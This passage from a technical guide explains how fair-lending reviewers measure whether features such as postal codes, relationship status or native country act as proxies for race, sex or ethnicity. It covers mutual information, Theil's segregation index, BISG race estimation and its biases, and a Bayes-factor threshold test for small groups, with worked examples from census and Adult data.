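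The remedy is to mark such columns as discrete with the *discrete_features* setting. The function then returns the plug-in estimate without correcting for bias, so the meaningless column with 1,000 categories would still score about 0.05. Marking a continuous column as discrete is worse, because if every applicant's income is different, each income becomes its own category and income appears to be a perfect proxy.

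### Missing values

The function also rejects tables with missing values. Reviewers who delete incomplete rows to get around this can lose information, because a blank can itself reveal the protected attribute. Suppose half of a lender's applicants are women, and 40% of women but only 2% of men fill in a field for a previous surname. Whether the field is blank gives 0.128 nats of information about sex, or 19% of the entropy of sex. Deleting the rows with blanks removes that information and leaves a table in which 95% of the applicants are women.

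For a categorical column, the reviewer can add "missing" as a category. For a continuous column, the chain rule gives the total as the sum of two terms. The first is the mutual information between S and whether the value is missing. The second is the score among the people who have a value, multiplied by their share of the records.

Deleting rows also distorts the ranking, because smaller samples have more upward bias. Romano and colleagues simulated unrelated variables with between 20 and 100 records and scored them by squared correlation. The sample of 20 was most likely to rank first.

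### Testing many features

If a lender tests 200 columns that are unrelated to the protected attribute at the 5% level, about ten will appear related to it by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so the lender flags a column only if its p-value is below 0.00025. Holm's method also limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%, but it is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/200, the next with 0.05/199 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold.

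Either method needs at least 3,999 shuffles for 200 columns. With 999, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so no column could pass, however strong a proxy it was. Using b/m as the p-value instead can let columns pass by chance. In Phipson and Smyth's example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes would have a p-value of exactly zero by chance and would survive any correction.

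Such strict protection against false positives may be wrong for a first screening, because a missed proxy can end up in the model, while a false positive takes some of an analyst's time. The Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the flagged columns, passes more real proxies to the next stage. In a table with millions of rows, the choice of method hardly matters because any of these tests will flag nearly every column, and the reviewer has to decide by the size of the corrected score.

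## Measuring what a postal code reveals about race

A postal code is one of the easiest proxies for race to measure. Census offices count the residents of every small area by race, so a reviewer can work out how much an address reveals about race without looking at any loan applications. Sociologists have done the same calculation for decades to measure how segregated a city is.

### Segregation as mutual information

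Suppose a city has 1,000 residents, half of them Black and half white, and two postal codes of 500 people each. The first code is 90% Black and the second is 10% Black. The entropy of race is 0.693 nats across the city and 0.325 nats within either code. Knowing a resident's postal code therefore reduces the entropy of race by 0.368 nats, or 53%.

The mutual information depends on where the postal boundaries run as well as on where people live. If the post office merged the two codes, everyone would have the same code and the mutual information would fall to zero, even though nobody had moved.

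The 53% is a value of a segregation index that the economists Henri Theil and Anthony Finizza proposed in 1971. *From First Principles to Multi-scale Decomposition* (Sahasrabuddhe and Lambiotte, 2025) points out that this index is the mutual information between race and place divided by the entropy of race. Sociologists write it H, the same letter as entropy, so "Theil's index" is less confusing. The index is 0 if every area has the same racial mix as the city and 1 if no area contains more than one group.

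Sean Reardon and Glenn Firebaugh later described three ways to build a segregation index for several groups, which measure how far each area's mix departs from the city's, how much less diverse the areas are than the city, or how strongly race and place are associated. Sahasrabuddhe and Lambiotte show that all three lead to mutual information if the index must behave sensibly when areas or groups are merged. In the diversity version, for example, they require a city's diversity to equal the diversity between broad groups plus the average diversity within them. Shannon entropy is the only continuous measure that meets this requirement, apart from the choice of unit. David Frankel and Oscar Volij had earlier identified a set of properties that only the ranking of places by mutual information satisfies.

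The most widely used segregation measure is the dissimilarity index. It is 0.8 in the invented city, because 80% of the Black residents would have to move to the other postal code for both to have the same racial mix. The index is easy to explain, but it does not split into parts for larger and smaller areas, which a reviewer needs to choose between a full postal code and a shortened one.

Theil's index is a poor guide to which postal codes do the revealing. *The Divergence Index* (2015), by Elizabeth Roberto, objects that it measures relative diversity rather than segregation, and that this causes most trouble in local results. Take a city that is 10% Black with one postal code that is half Black. The entropy is 0.693 nats inside that code and 0.325 nats in the city, so the code contributes a negative amount to the average. Yet a lender who learns that an applicant lives there should raise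 the probability that the applicant is Black from 10% to 50%. The Kullback-Leibler divergence captures this change. For each group, it multiplies the group's share of the code by the logarithm of the ratio between that share and the group's share of the city, and then adds up the results:

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.511 nats

The two calculations give the same mutual information when averaged over all postal codes, weighted by population. To list the codes that matter most, a reviewer should rank them by divergence.

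### How much American addresses reveal

Elbers (2024), in *Explaining changes in US residential segregation through patterns of population change*, calculated Theil's index for two groups at a time in 224 US metropolitan areas, using counts for census blocks, the smallest areas for which the census publishes data. For Black and white residents, the population-weighted average fell from 58% in 1990 to 45% in 2020. In 2020 it was 31% for Hispanic and white residents and 30% for Asian and white residents, and neither figure had changed by more than a few points since 1990.

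The invented city's 53% equals the real Black–white average for 2000. The 45% for 2020 is close to the 43% of the entropy of sex that the relationship column removes in the Adult data. By this measure, a person's block reveals whether they are Black or white about as well as relationship categories such as "Husband" and "Wife" reveal their sex.

The numbers are smaller in nats because few metropolitan areas have two groups of equal size. Where Black people make up 15% of the Black and white population, the entropy of race is 0.423 nats, and 45% of that is 0.19 nats. Dividing by entropy makes cities comparable, but *Entropy-based Segregation Indices*, by Ricardo Mora and Javier Ruiz-Castillo, recommends undivided mutual information for splitting segregation into parts and for tracking changes in segregation separately from changes in group sizes. Within one lender's table the entropy of race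 is fixed, so a reviewer can do the arithmetic in nats and divide by the entropy at the end.

Carlson, Logan and Won, in *The Changing Spatial Pattern of Metropolitan Racial Segregation, 1900-2020*, followed Black–white segregation in 219 metropolitan areas over a longer period. They used block groups, which are larger than blocks, or similar areas in the earlier censuses. The average index rose from 0.217 in 1900 to 0.739 in 1960 and fell to 0.389 in 2020. Their 2020 value is lower than Elbers's partly because larger areas reveal less about race, but the studies also chose and weighted metropolitan areas differently.

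Block figures for 2020 call for some caution because the Census Bureau added random noise to the counts to protect people's privacy. The noise affects small areas and small groups most. Elbers repeated part of the analysis with census tracts, which are larger than blocks, and compared the two sets of results. The correlation was about 0.93 for the 1990s and the 2000s but 0.85 for the 2010s, and comparisons involving Asian residents accounted for much of the drop.

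### Three-digit codes, full codes and coordinates

Lenders can record an address at several levels of detail, and the chain rule shows how much information each level adds. Suppose that 400 of the 500 people in the first postal code of the invented city live on all-Black blocks, and the other 100 live on blocks that are half Black and half white. The second code has the same pattern with the races reversed. Once the block is known, race is uncertain only for the fifth of residents on mixed blocks, so the remaining entropy is 0.2 × 0.693 = 0.139 nats. The block therefore reveals 0.554 nats, or 80% of the entropy of race. The postal code alone provides 0.368 nats, and the block adds the other 0.186.

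The postal code removes 53% of the city's entropy in race, leaving 47%. Within either postal code, the block removes 57% of the remaining entropy. Weighted by the 47%, that is 27% of the city's entropy, so the code and block together remove 80%. Studies of segregation apply the same weights when they split Theil's index by level.

Carlson and colleagues split the index into four parts for each census year. Multiplying their average shares for 2020 by the average index gives a rough idea of what each further detail about an address adds:

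| Detail about the address | Share of the total | Approximate addition to Theil's index |
|---|---|---|
| Central city or suburbs | 16% | 0.06 |
| Which suburb | 33% | 0.13 |
| Which neighbourhood of the central city | 38% | 0.15 |
| Which neighbourhood of the suburb | 14% | 0.05 |

The town name alone carries almost half of the information. In 1950 it carried 6%, and nearly all the rest came from differences between neighbourhoods within central cities. Coarser addresses therefore conceal less about race than they once did. Elbers uses blocks and attributes roughly a third of Black–white segregation in 2020 to differences between towns. This share is smaller because blocks capture more of the variation within towns.

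US postal codes (ZIP codes) do not line up with census areas, so none of these figures applies to them exactly. But the chain rule does apply to a full ZIP code and its first three digits, because the three-digit area always contains the area of the full code. Three-digit areas have several hundred thousand residents on average, and some follow city limits closely. Chicago, for example, has the prefix 606, while its suburbs have others. A lender that keeps only three digits removes most differences between neighbourhoods and between neighbouring suburbs, but may keep the difference between a city and its suburbs. It also keeps differences between regions of the country, which the metropolitan averages do not include.

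Sahasrabuddhe and Lambiotte analysed the 2021 census of England and Wales, which asked 59.6 million people to choose one of 19 ethnic groups. Local authority districts, with a median population of about 142,000, carry more than half as much information about ethnicity as the smallest census areas. A bank that lends across the whole country could therefore learn a good deal about applicants' ethnicity from their districts alone.

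The next three levels down in the English census have median populations of about 8,000, 1,600 and 300. Going from the first to the second adds only 7% of the information about broad ethnic groups, and the final step to 300 adds much more. A full US ZIP code has about 10,000 residents on average, close to the first level. If American neighbourhoods followed the same pattern, which would need checking, areas slightly smaller than a ZIP code would reveal little more about race, while precise addresses would reveal far more.

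Coordinates reveal at least as much as any postal code, since anyone with a map can derive the code from them. At full precision they identify a household, and people who live together usually share a race. A model can't learn anything from an address that appears only once, but it can divide the map into regions whose boundaries may follow racial divisions more closely than postal boundaries do. A reviewer should test latitude and longitude together, at the precision the model receives. A lender's table has few applicants per small area, so the raw mutual information score needs correcting for chance, as it does for any column with many categories.

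### Choosing the city and the groups

A national average can be badly wrong for one lender. Harrow, in London, and Luton, north of it, have similar populations and similar ethnic diversity, including many white and many Asian residents. In Harrow the groups live fairly evenly mixed, and the mutual information between smallest census area and broad ethnic group is 0.06 nats. In Luton, where white neighbourhoods surround an Asian centre, it is 0.17 nats. A postal-code column could therefore pass a review in one town and fail in the other.

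Broad ethnic groups can also hide much of what an address reveals about ethnicity. In the London borough of Croydon, sorting people into five broad groups instead of 19 detailed ones loses 48% of this information. The white group accounts for 39% of the loss, because white British residents are concentrated in the south of the borough and other white residents in the north. The Asian group accounts for 32%, although it is only 18% of the population. Within this group, Indian and Pakistani residents live in partly different areas.

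Sahasrabuddhe and Lambiotte also tried two ways to divide Croydon's residents into two groups. Separating white people from everyone else keeps 30% of the information, and separating white British people from everyone else keeps 37%. In 21 other London boroughs, however, separating white people from everyone else keeps more. The researchers did not test these differences for statistical significance. Still, a reviewer who tests only "white" against "not white" could miss a link to national origin, which is also a protected attribute in US lending.

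### Applicants are not residents

Census counts describe the people who live in an area, and a lender's applicants can differ from them. For example, the applicants may come mostly from certain areas. If 90% of applicants come from the second postal code in the invented city, only 18% of the applicants are Black, and the postal code reveals 0.146 nats about race, or 31% of the entropy of race. A reviewer can correct for this by weighting each code by its number of applicants.

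Second, the people who apply may not be typical of their neighbourhood. Suppose the two codes send equal numbers of applicants, but the applicants from the first code are 60% Black instead of 90%, perhaps because the lender's advertising reaches mostly the white residents of that code. The postal code then provides 0.148 nats of information about race, or 23% of the entropy of race. Census data do not record who applied, so the difference can be detected only with data on the applicants' own race.

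US law requires mortgage lenders to collect that information, but it generally forbids lenders to ask for it when they offer other consumer credit.

### Estimating race from name and address

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) fills the gap with an estimate. For an applicant with surname s who lives in area g, it works as follows:

1. Look up the surname in census tables, which give the share of people with that name who belong to each group, P(r|s).
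2. For each group, find the share of all its members who live in the applicant's area, P(g|r).
3. Multiply the two numbers for each group.
4. Divide each product by the sum of the products, so that the results add up to 1.

In symbols,

P(r|s,g) = P(r|s) P(g|r) / Σ P(r′|s) P(g|r′)

where the sum runs over all the groups.

Suppose that 40% of the people with a certain surname in the invented city are Black and 60% are white. The first postal code contains 90% of the city's Black residents and 10% of its white residents. For an applicant with that surname from the first code, the products are 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 0.36/0.42, or 86%. For someone with the same surname in the second code, it is 7%.

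The reviewer can then assign each applicant to the most probable group or use the probabilities as weights. With weights, the first applicant counts as 0.86 toward the Black group and 0.14 toward the white group. BIFSG, a newer version of the method, also uses first names.

The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, call this assumption strong and often implausible. For instance, relatives with the same surname often live near one another.

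The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau relied on BISG estimates in its case against Ally Bank, a car lender, which ended in a $98 million settlement in 2013. Republican staff of a US House committee later dismissed the bureau's analysis as "junk science".

### Random errors make a proxy look weaker

Random mistakes in the race labels make the measured link between any feature and race too weak. Suppose the invented city has the wrong race on record for a randomly chosen 10% of each group. Records for the first postal code would then show 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% Black residents instead of 90%, and the second would show 18%. The measured mutual information would fall from 0.368 to 0.222 nats, and the share of entropy from 53% to 32%.

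Real error rates can be higher. Xin and colleagues tested BIFSG on about 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race and lived in the 100 postal codes with the most voters. They assigned each voter to the most probable group. They report accuracies of 86% for white and 74% for Black voters, but these are the shares of people given each label who belonged to that group. By their counts, the method labelled only 65% of Black voters as Black and 32% as white.

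If errors occurred at random in the invented city at the same rates as among Black and white voters who received one of those two labels, the postal code would appear to reveal 0.13 nats about race, a little over a third of the true amount.

A reviewer who knows the error rates can undo the shrinkage. Sharma gives the formula for estimates in the form of probabilities. If members of a group receive an average probability μ₁, and everyone else receives an average of μ₀, then an area where the group's true share is p will show an apparent share of

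p × μ₁ + (1 − p) × μ₀

With μ₁ = 0.9 and μ₀ = 0.1, an area whose true share is 0.95 appears to have a share of 0.86. A test that flags areas at 0.95 would miss it, so Sharma lowers the threshold to 0.86.

To correct the mutual information, the reviewer can solve the formula for the true shares. The 82% in the mislabelled city becomes (0.82 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 90%, and recalculating from the corrected shares gives 0.368 nats again. The correction requires a sample of people whose race is known, to measure μ₁ and μ₀, and error rates that are the same at every value of the feature under test.

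### Why testing a postal code against BISG is circular

A postal code breaks that last condition, because BISG uses the address to produce the estimate. Sharma says the correction fails in this case. The errors can inflate the measure instead of shrinking it, or simply reproduce the census figures.

A reviewer who assigns each applicant to the most probable group inflates the mutual information. In the invented city, the reviewer labels an applicant from the first postal code Black unless more than 90% of people with their surname are white. If no surname is that distinctive, the method labels everyone in the first code Black and everyone in the second code white. The postal code then appears to determine race completely, and the estimated mutual information is 0.693 nats instead of 0.368.

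Using the probabilities as weights avoids the exaggeration, but the result can still reflect the census figures for residents rather than the actual applicants. Suppose the surnames carry no information. Every applicant from the first code then gets a weight of 0.9 for being Black. If the real applicants from that code are 60% Black, as in the earlier example, the true score is 0.148 nats, but the weighted test still gives 0.368. Informative surnames reduce this error but do not remove it.

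The same effect appears among real voters in North Carolina. In an average postal code, BIFSG counted about 540 too few Black voters. The error shifted upward by about 224 voters for every 1,000 Black voters a postal code had beyond what the statewide share would predict. BIFSG therefore exaggerated the difference between the most heavily Black areas and other areas.

Xin and colleagues tested how such errors affect an audit of prices. They gave each voter the average car insurance premium quoted for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same postal code. With self-reported race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters did. The researchers calculated that this gap would shrink to $1.71 if the mislabelling merely mixed the groups together. But when they ran the ordinary audit, with estimated race and the actual premiums, the gap was $3.42, 29% larger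 than the gap with self-reported race.

Both the premium and the estimate of race depended on the postal code, so errors in the estimate were correlated with the premium. After adjustment for age, gender and the area's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger with estimated race ($2.27) than with reported race ($1.74). For Asian and Hispanic voters, by contrast, estimated race made the unadjusted gaps too small. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that estimated race always overstates the gap.

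The study covers one state, one estimation method and one product, and its premiums were quotes for an imaginary driver instead of prices people paid. But the mechanism should apply wherever the audited quantity varies with address.

For a postal code, it is more honest to use census counts directly, weighted by the number of applicants from each code, and to report the result as a measure of residents. Another option is to estimate race from the surname alone. If surname and location are unrelated among people of the same race, as BISG assumes, the errors will not depend on the postal code, so the score will be too low and the reviewer can treat it as a minimum. That minimum may be very low for Black and white Americans, who share many surnames, and relatives who live near one another can still raise the score.

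### What two separate data sets can establish

The difficulty goes beyond BISG. A lender has one table with addresses and loan decisions but no race, and the census has another with addresses and race but no loan decisions. No identifier links the people in the two tables. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that, except under unrealistically strong conditions, such data can only limit the difference in approval rates between groups to a range.

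Suppose the lender receives 100 applications from each postal code of the invented city, and that the applicants have the same racial mix as the residents. It approves 50 applications from the first code and 80 from the second. In the first code, between 40 and 50 of the 90 Black applicants were approved, because at most 10 approvals could have gone to white applicants. In the second code, anywhere from 0 to 10 of the 10 Black applicants were approved. Overall, the lender approved between 40% and 60% of the Black applicants and, correspondingly, between 90% and 70% of the white ones, a gap of between 50 and 10 percentage points.

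An audit that weights each applicant by the racial mix of the postal code would report a gap of 24 points. That estimate assumes that Black and white applicants from the same code had the same chance of approval, which is what an investigation of discrimination is meant to test. Kallus and colleagues call such single estimates "fundamentally spurious" and recommend reporting the range. In the example, the range is still useful because it excludes a gap of zero.

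The range narrows as the address and surname reveal more about race. If each postal code contained only one racial group, the two tables would give the exact gap. So the features that most worry a reviewer as proxies also make it possible to audit without recorded race.

The problem also affects the search for proxies. To calculate the mutual information between race and a column such as occupation, a reviewer needs their joint distribution among the lender's applicants, which neither table contains. A reviewer who uses estimated race instead must assume that occupation and race are independent among people with the same name and address. The postal code is an exception because it appears in both tables. As Kallus and colleagues note, the two sources need not have the same number of people from each area, as long as the racial mix within each area is the same.

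### Getting access to recorded race

Using recorded race would remove most of these problems, and the obstacles are mainly legal. US law bans companies from asking for it outside mortgages. Customers may also not want to answer, and some will worry about how the company might use the information. Xin and colleagues point to an alternative that the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation described in 2023. A trusted third party holds the demographic data, links it to the company's records and runs the tests, so the company never sees anyone's race. Some insurance regulators are moving towards estimates instead. Colorado's draft testing rules and guidance from New York both raise the possibility of inferring race when insurers have no record of it.

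EU data-protection law puts racial or ethnic origin in a special category of data that companies may process only on narrow grounds. Sex and age are not in that category, so European lenders can test for bias by sex or age much more easily. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, also allows providers of high-risk AI systems, which include most systems that score people's creditworthiness, to process special-category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, delete it once the bias has been corrected, and record why it was needed.

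This permission covers companies that develop high-risk systems, but not a bank that buys its scoring model from a vendor. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to companies that use AI systems and to systems outside the high-risk category. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and such a bank should check how closely the final wording follows the proposal before collecting anyone's ethnicity for testing.

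## Setting a threshold when some groups are small

Once every column has a corrected score, the reviewer has to decide which scores are high enough to need a closer look. A single cut-off for all features and protected groups, though the simplest policy, fails for small groups because membership in a small group has so little entropy that even a perfect proxy gets a low score.

### Small groups have low ceilings

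If a feature perfectly identifies a group that makes up 1% of applicants, its mutual information with group membership equals the entropy of membership, 0.01 × ln(1/0.01) + 0.99 × ln(1/0.99), or 0.056 nats. No feature can score higher for that group. In the Adult data, occupation scores 0.099 nats for sex, even though it is far from a perfect proxy.

| Group's share of the records | Highest possible score (nats) | What a score of 0.05 nats represents |
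|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 7% of the entropy |
| 10% | 0.325 | 15% |
| 3% | 0.135 | 37% |
| 1% | 0.056 | 89% |

With a cut-off of 0.05 nats, a lender would catch a modest proxy for sex but only the most complete proxies for a group that makes up 1% of the data. With a cut-off of 0.1 nats, it could never flag a proxy for a group that makes up 2% or less.

Dividing by the entropy of race as a whole still gives proxies for small groups low scores. In the Adult data, a feature that identified the 1% group perfectly and revealed nothing else would remove 0.056 of the 0.551 nats of entropy in the race column, or 10%. Native country removes 17% and would rank above it. The reviewer has to turn race into one yes/no column per group and divide the feature's mutual information with each column by that column's entropy, which gives the perfect proxy a score of 100% for its group.

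One lender's auditor avoided the ceiling by using a different measure. In 2020 the lending company Upstart agreed with two advocacy groups to let a law firm test its model as an independent monitor. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) describes how the firm and its consultants scored every input variable by Information Value, with 0.3 as the cut-off for further analysis. Information Value is usually defined as

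Σ (P(x|member) − P(x|non-member)) × ln( P(x|member) / P(x|non-member) )

This measure compares a feature's distribution inside the group with its distribution outside it, so the group's size does not limit the score. Every variable scored below 0.1 for race and national origin. A year later, Relman Colfax found no features above 0.3 for sex but some above 0.3 for being 62 or older. Judging by the score of the monitor's random-guessing baseline, borrowers of that age made up only about 6% of the data. Mutual information with a group of that size cannot exceed about 0.23 nats, so a cut-off of 0.3 nats would have missed those features however well they predicted membership in the group.

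The 0.3 threshold has no basis in discrimination law. The monitor described it as common in the statistical literature and cited an article on the website Towards Data Science. Upstart later adopted a procedure modelled on the monitor's, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024).

### What each value contributes

Information Value and mutual information are both sums over all of a feature's values, so a very revealing value counts for little if few people have it. To find such values, a reviewer can split the mutual information into one contribution per value. The information that a single value x gives about S is

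i(x) = Σ P(s|x) ln( P(s|x) / P(s) )

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which the previous section used to rank postal codes. Neuroscientists call it specific surprise and use it to measure how much one response of a nerve cell reveals about a stimulus, as *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) explains. The average of i(x), weighted by the share of people with each value x, is I(X;S).

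In the Adult data, 99.87% of the people recorded as "Wife" are women, compared with 33.15% of everyone. The value therefore gives

0.9987 × ln(0.9987/0.3315) + 0.0013 × ln(0.0013/0.6685) = 1.09 nats

For "Husband" the same calculation gives 0.40 nats. Being male is less surprising in a table that is two-thirds men.

| Relationship | Women | Information per person (nats) | Share of all people | Contribution to the score (nats) |
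|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husband | 0.0% | 0.402 | 40.4% | 0.162 |
| Wife | 99.9% | 1.093 | 4.8% | 0.052 |
| Unmarried | 76.6% | 0.397 | 10.5% | 0.042 |
| Not in family | 46.7% | 0.039 | 25.8% | 0.010 |
| Own child | 44.5% | 0.028 | 15.5% | 0.004 |
| Other relative | 45.8% | 0.034 | 3.1% | 0.001 |

Before rounding, the contributions add up to 0.272 nats, the score of the whole column. "Wife" gives almost three times as much information per person as "Husband" but contributes only a third as much to the score, because the table has more than eight husbands for every wife.

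Subtracting entropies instead, as Theil's index does, would give the same total but make some contributions negative. *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus* describes the divergence as the only way to split mutual information that never gives a negative contribution.

In a small group, a value can reveal even more per person and still barely affect the score. Everyone from Laos in the Adult data is in the Asian and Pacific Islander group, which makes up 3.1% of the table. The value "Laos" therefore gives ln(1/0.031), or 3.5 nats per person, more than three times as much as "Wife", but it contributes only 0.0016 nats to the native-country score.

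### Testing the most revealing value

In November 2026 Sharma proposed a test that divides a feature into regions. Each value of a categorical column is a region. For a numerical column, the reviewer can sort the records and cut them into, say, ten equal parts. The test statistic is the highest rate of group membership in any region, and the feature counts as a proxy if that rate reaches a threshold, T.

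A fixed threshold such as 95% would bring back the problem of small groups. If half of all applicants are women, the odds that an applicant is a woman are 19 times higher in a region that is 95% women than among all applicants. For a group that makes up 3% of applicants, the odds would have to be 614 times higher for a region to reach 95%, and for a group that makes up 80%, only 4.75 times higher.

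Sharma fixes the factor instead. The Bayes factor, B, is how many times more common a region is among members of the group than among everyone else, and multiplying the group's overall odds by B gives the odds within the region. If π is the group's share of all records, the threshold is

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

When B is 19, T is 95% for a group that makes up half the records, 37% for a 3% group and 16% for a 1% group.

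A region with few records can have a high rate by chance, so Sharma compares T with a cautious estimate, the lower end of an interval around the observed rate.

### The simulated comparison

Sharma compared the test with five other measures on the 10,000 simulated records used to show the weakness of correlation. The protected group made up 20% of the records, so the threshold at a Bayes factor of 19 was 82.6%. Two of the five simulated features were unrelated to group membership. In the third, the rate of membership rose smoothly with the feature. The fourth had the narrow band described in the section on calculating mutual information, and the fifth was a yes/no column that was "yes" for only 1% of the records. Sharma then varied how strongly the last three features were linked to membership.

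The other measures were mutual information, Cramér's V, the correlation coefficient, distance correlation (which also detects curved relationships) and AUC. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member has a higher value than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Simulated feature | Highest membership rate (lower estimate) | Mutual information (nats) | Cramér's V | Correlation | Distance correlation | AUC |
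|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, weak link | 0.31 | 0.014 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Rare value, very strong link | 0.92 | 0.014 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Narrow band, very strong link | 0.91 | 0.147 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Smooth, very strong link | 0.95 | 0.315 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

The first two rows have the same mutual information, about 3% of the entropy, so no cut-off for mutual information can separate them. With the weak smooth link, only about a third of the most revealing tenth of records belong to members. With the rare value, a person with a "yes" is almost certainly a member. Cramér's V and the two correlations barely distinguish the two cases, and AUC ranks them in the wrong order. Information Value would not have helped much either, since the rare value scores about 0.22, below the monitor's cut-off of 0.3.

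A value that covers 1% of the records could not score above about 0.016 nats here, even if everyone with that value belonged to the group. The low score correctly measures how much the column reveals on average. But a reviewer also needs to know whether a model could use the column to single out some members of the group, and the average doesn't show this.

Sharma is nearly right to conclude that the proposed statistic is the only one of the six that behaves the same way for all kinds of feature. At the strength that should have put each feature exactly on the threshold of 0.826, the statistic was 0.81 for the smooth feature, 0.78 for the band and 0.74 for the rare value. The caution built into the lower estimate reduces the statistic most where records are fewest, so a rare value needs a stronger link before the test flags it.

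### Native country and Asian-Pacific Islanders

Sharma also ran the test on the Adult data, treating every value of every categorical column as a candidate, again with a Bayes factor of 19. It flagged "Husband" for men, and "Wife" and the occupation "private household service" for women. Women made up 94% of the 242 people in that occupation. For race it flagged only countries: Jamaica and Haiti for Black respondents, the Dominican Republic and Ecuador for "Other", and nine values for Asian and Pacific Islander respondents, including the Philippines, China, India and Vietnam.

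Ranking the same candidates by mutual information gives a strange result for Asian-Pacific Islanders. The United States is the top native country at 0.035 nats, ahead of the Philippines (0.019), China (0.008) and Vietnam (0.006). Yet only 1% of people born in the United States belong to the group, compared with 95% of those born in the Philippines and 98% of those born in China or Vietnam.

"United States" scores highest because 43,832 people have that value and about 22% of the other 5,010 are Asian or Pacific Islander. A yes/no column for it does carry information about the group, but its score doesn't help a reviewer find which countries identify people. The result is still a fair argument for scoring each group separately. The score of 0.035 nats is 25% of the entropy of membership in this group, so the full native-country column must remove at least 25% of that entropy. The full column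 removes 17% of the entropy of race as a whole.

(US lenders could not use native country in any case, because national origin is itself a protected attribute. The data only illustrate the method.)

### Weak points of the test

Upstart funded the research, employs Sharma and has applied for patents on parts of the method. Readers can check the arithmetic by hand, so the main concern is whether the simulated examples favour the test, and one of them does.

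The narrow band covered exactly one-tenth of the records and lined up with one of the ten bins. If it had instead been split evenly between two bins, it would still be 83% members, but each of those bins would also contain ordinary records and be only 48% members, far below the threshold, so the test would miss it. Sharma acknowledges the problem and mentions sliding windows as a remedy, which would require testing thousands of overlapping regions. Mutual information calculated from the same ten bins would be about 0.052 nats, or 10% of the entropy, which is enough to attract attention.

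Narrower bins find smaller pockets but increase the noise. The lower estimate is meant to guard against this, but it gives little protection for the smallest groups. If only one applicant has some value, and that applicant belongs to a 1% group, the lower estimate is 23%. This is above the 16% threshold, so one person would make the column a proxy. In the Adult test, Sharma ignored values with fewer than 30 records, which removed Laos (23 people) and Cambodia (28). Both would otherwise have exceeded the threshold. A minimum count is necessary, but it excludes the kind of value the test is designed to find.

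The result also depends heavily on the choice of Bayes factor. Sharma describes 19 as illustrative and used 3 in another test, which checked whether education was a proxy for "some other race" in 2018 survey data from California. That group made up 11.7% of the records. Among people without a high-school diploma, the lower estimate of the group's share was 29%, just above the 28% threshold. With a factor of 19, the threshold would have been 72%, and the test would not have flagged education.

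A low factor also makes it more likely that a column is flagged by chance. With B at 3, the threshold for a 1% group is 2.9%, and three members among 30 people are enough to pass it. In a column unrelated to the group, about 0.3% of values with 30 people would pass by chance. If a lender's table had 1,000 postal codes with 30 applicants each, at least one code would almost certainly pass, and the column would be flagged. With B at 19, about nine members among 30 would be needed, which practically never happens by chance.

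Sharma suggests basing the factor on features that reviewers have already accepted, such as credit scores, which differ between groups. This would be consistent, but it would make existing practice the standard, so a new feature could reveal as much about group membership as a credit score does without anyone reviewing it. Using two factors would sort features into high, medium and low risk, like the red, yellow and green lists that lenders already keep.

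Finally, the test does not measure how much of a group a revealing value covers. Jamaica and Haiti together account for 170 of the roughly 4,700 Black respondents, or 3.6%, while the nine countries flagged for Asian-Pacific Islanders account for 58% of that group. The test flags native country in both cases, though a model could use it to single out most Asian-Pacific Islanders but very few Black respondents. It does not flag the category "Unmarried", which includes about 24% of Black respondents, because only 22% of the people in that category are Black.

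A value that covers few people can still matter. Weerts and colleagues point to the British case *James v Eastleigh*, in which a swimming pool gave free entry to anyone who had reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The policy disadvantaged only men aged 60 to 64, a small part of all men, but it was still direct discrimination because everyone it disadvantaged was a man.

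The plain membership rate matters for the same reason. UK courts have asked for an "exact correspondence" between the people a criterion disadvantages and the protected group. The Dominican Republic passed Sharma's threshold for "Other" although only 20% of the people born there were in that group. That rate is strong statistical evidence, since the group makes up less than 1% of the table, but it isn't an exact correspondence, because four in five of the people affected would be outside the group.

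### A rule that reports both measures

Share of entropy misses rare values, and the highest membership rate can miss pockets that fall between bins. A reviewer can cover both weaknesses by reporting the two together for each group:

1. Turn each protected attribute into yes/no columns, one per group, and test the feature against each column.
2. Calculate the share of entropy the feature removes, corrected for chance.
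3. Among values or bins with at least 30 people, find the one with the highest Bayes factor, using the lower estimate of the membership rate. Record the plain rate and the share of the group that has the value.
4. For numerical features, repeat step 3 with the bin boundaries shifted by half a bin.
5. Send the feature for closer review if, for any group, the share of entropy is at least 5% or the Bayes factor is at least 19.
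6. List the values with fewer than 30 people that would have passed, so that someone can check them by eye.

Some results for the Adult data look like this, with Bayes factors from Sharma:

| Feature and group | Share of entropy | Most revealing value | Membership rate | Bayes factor | Share of the group with this value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship, men | 43% | Husband | 100.0% | 2,502 | 60% |
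| Relationship, women | 43% | Wife | 99.9% | 667 | 14% |
| Occupation, women | 16% | Private household service | 94.2% | 21 | 1.4% |
| Native country, Asian-Pacific Islander | at least 25% | China | 97.5% | 519 | 8% |

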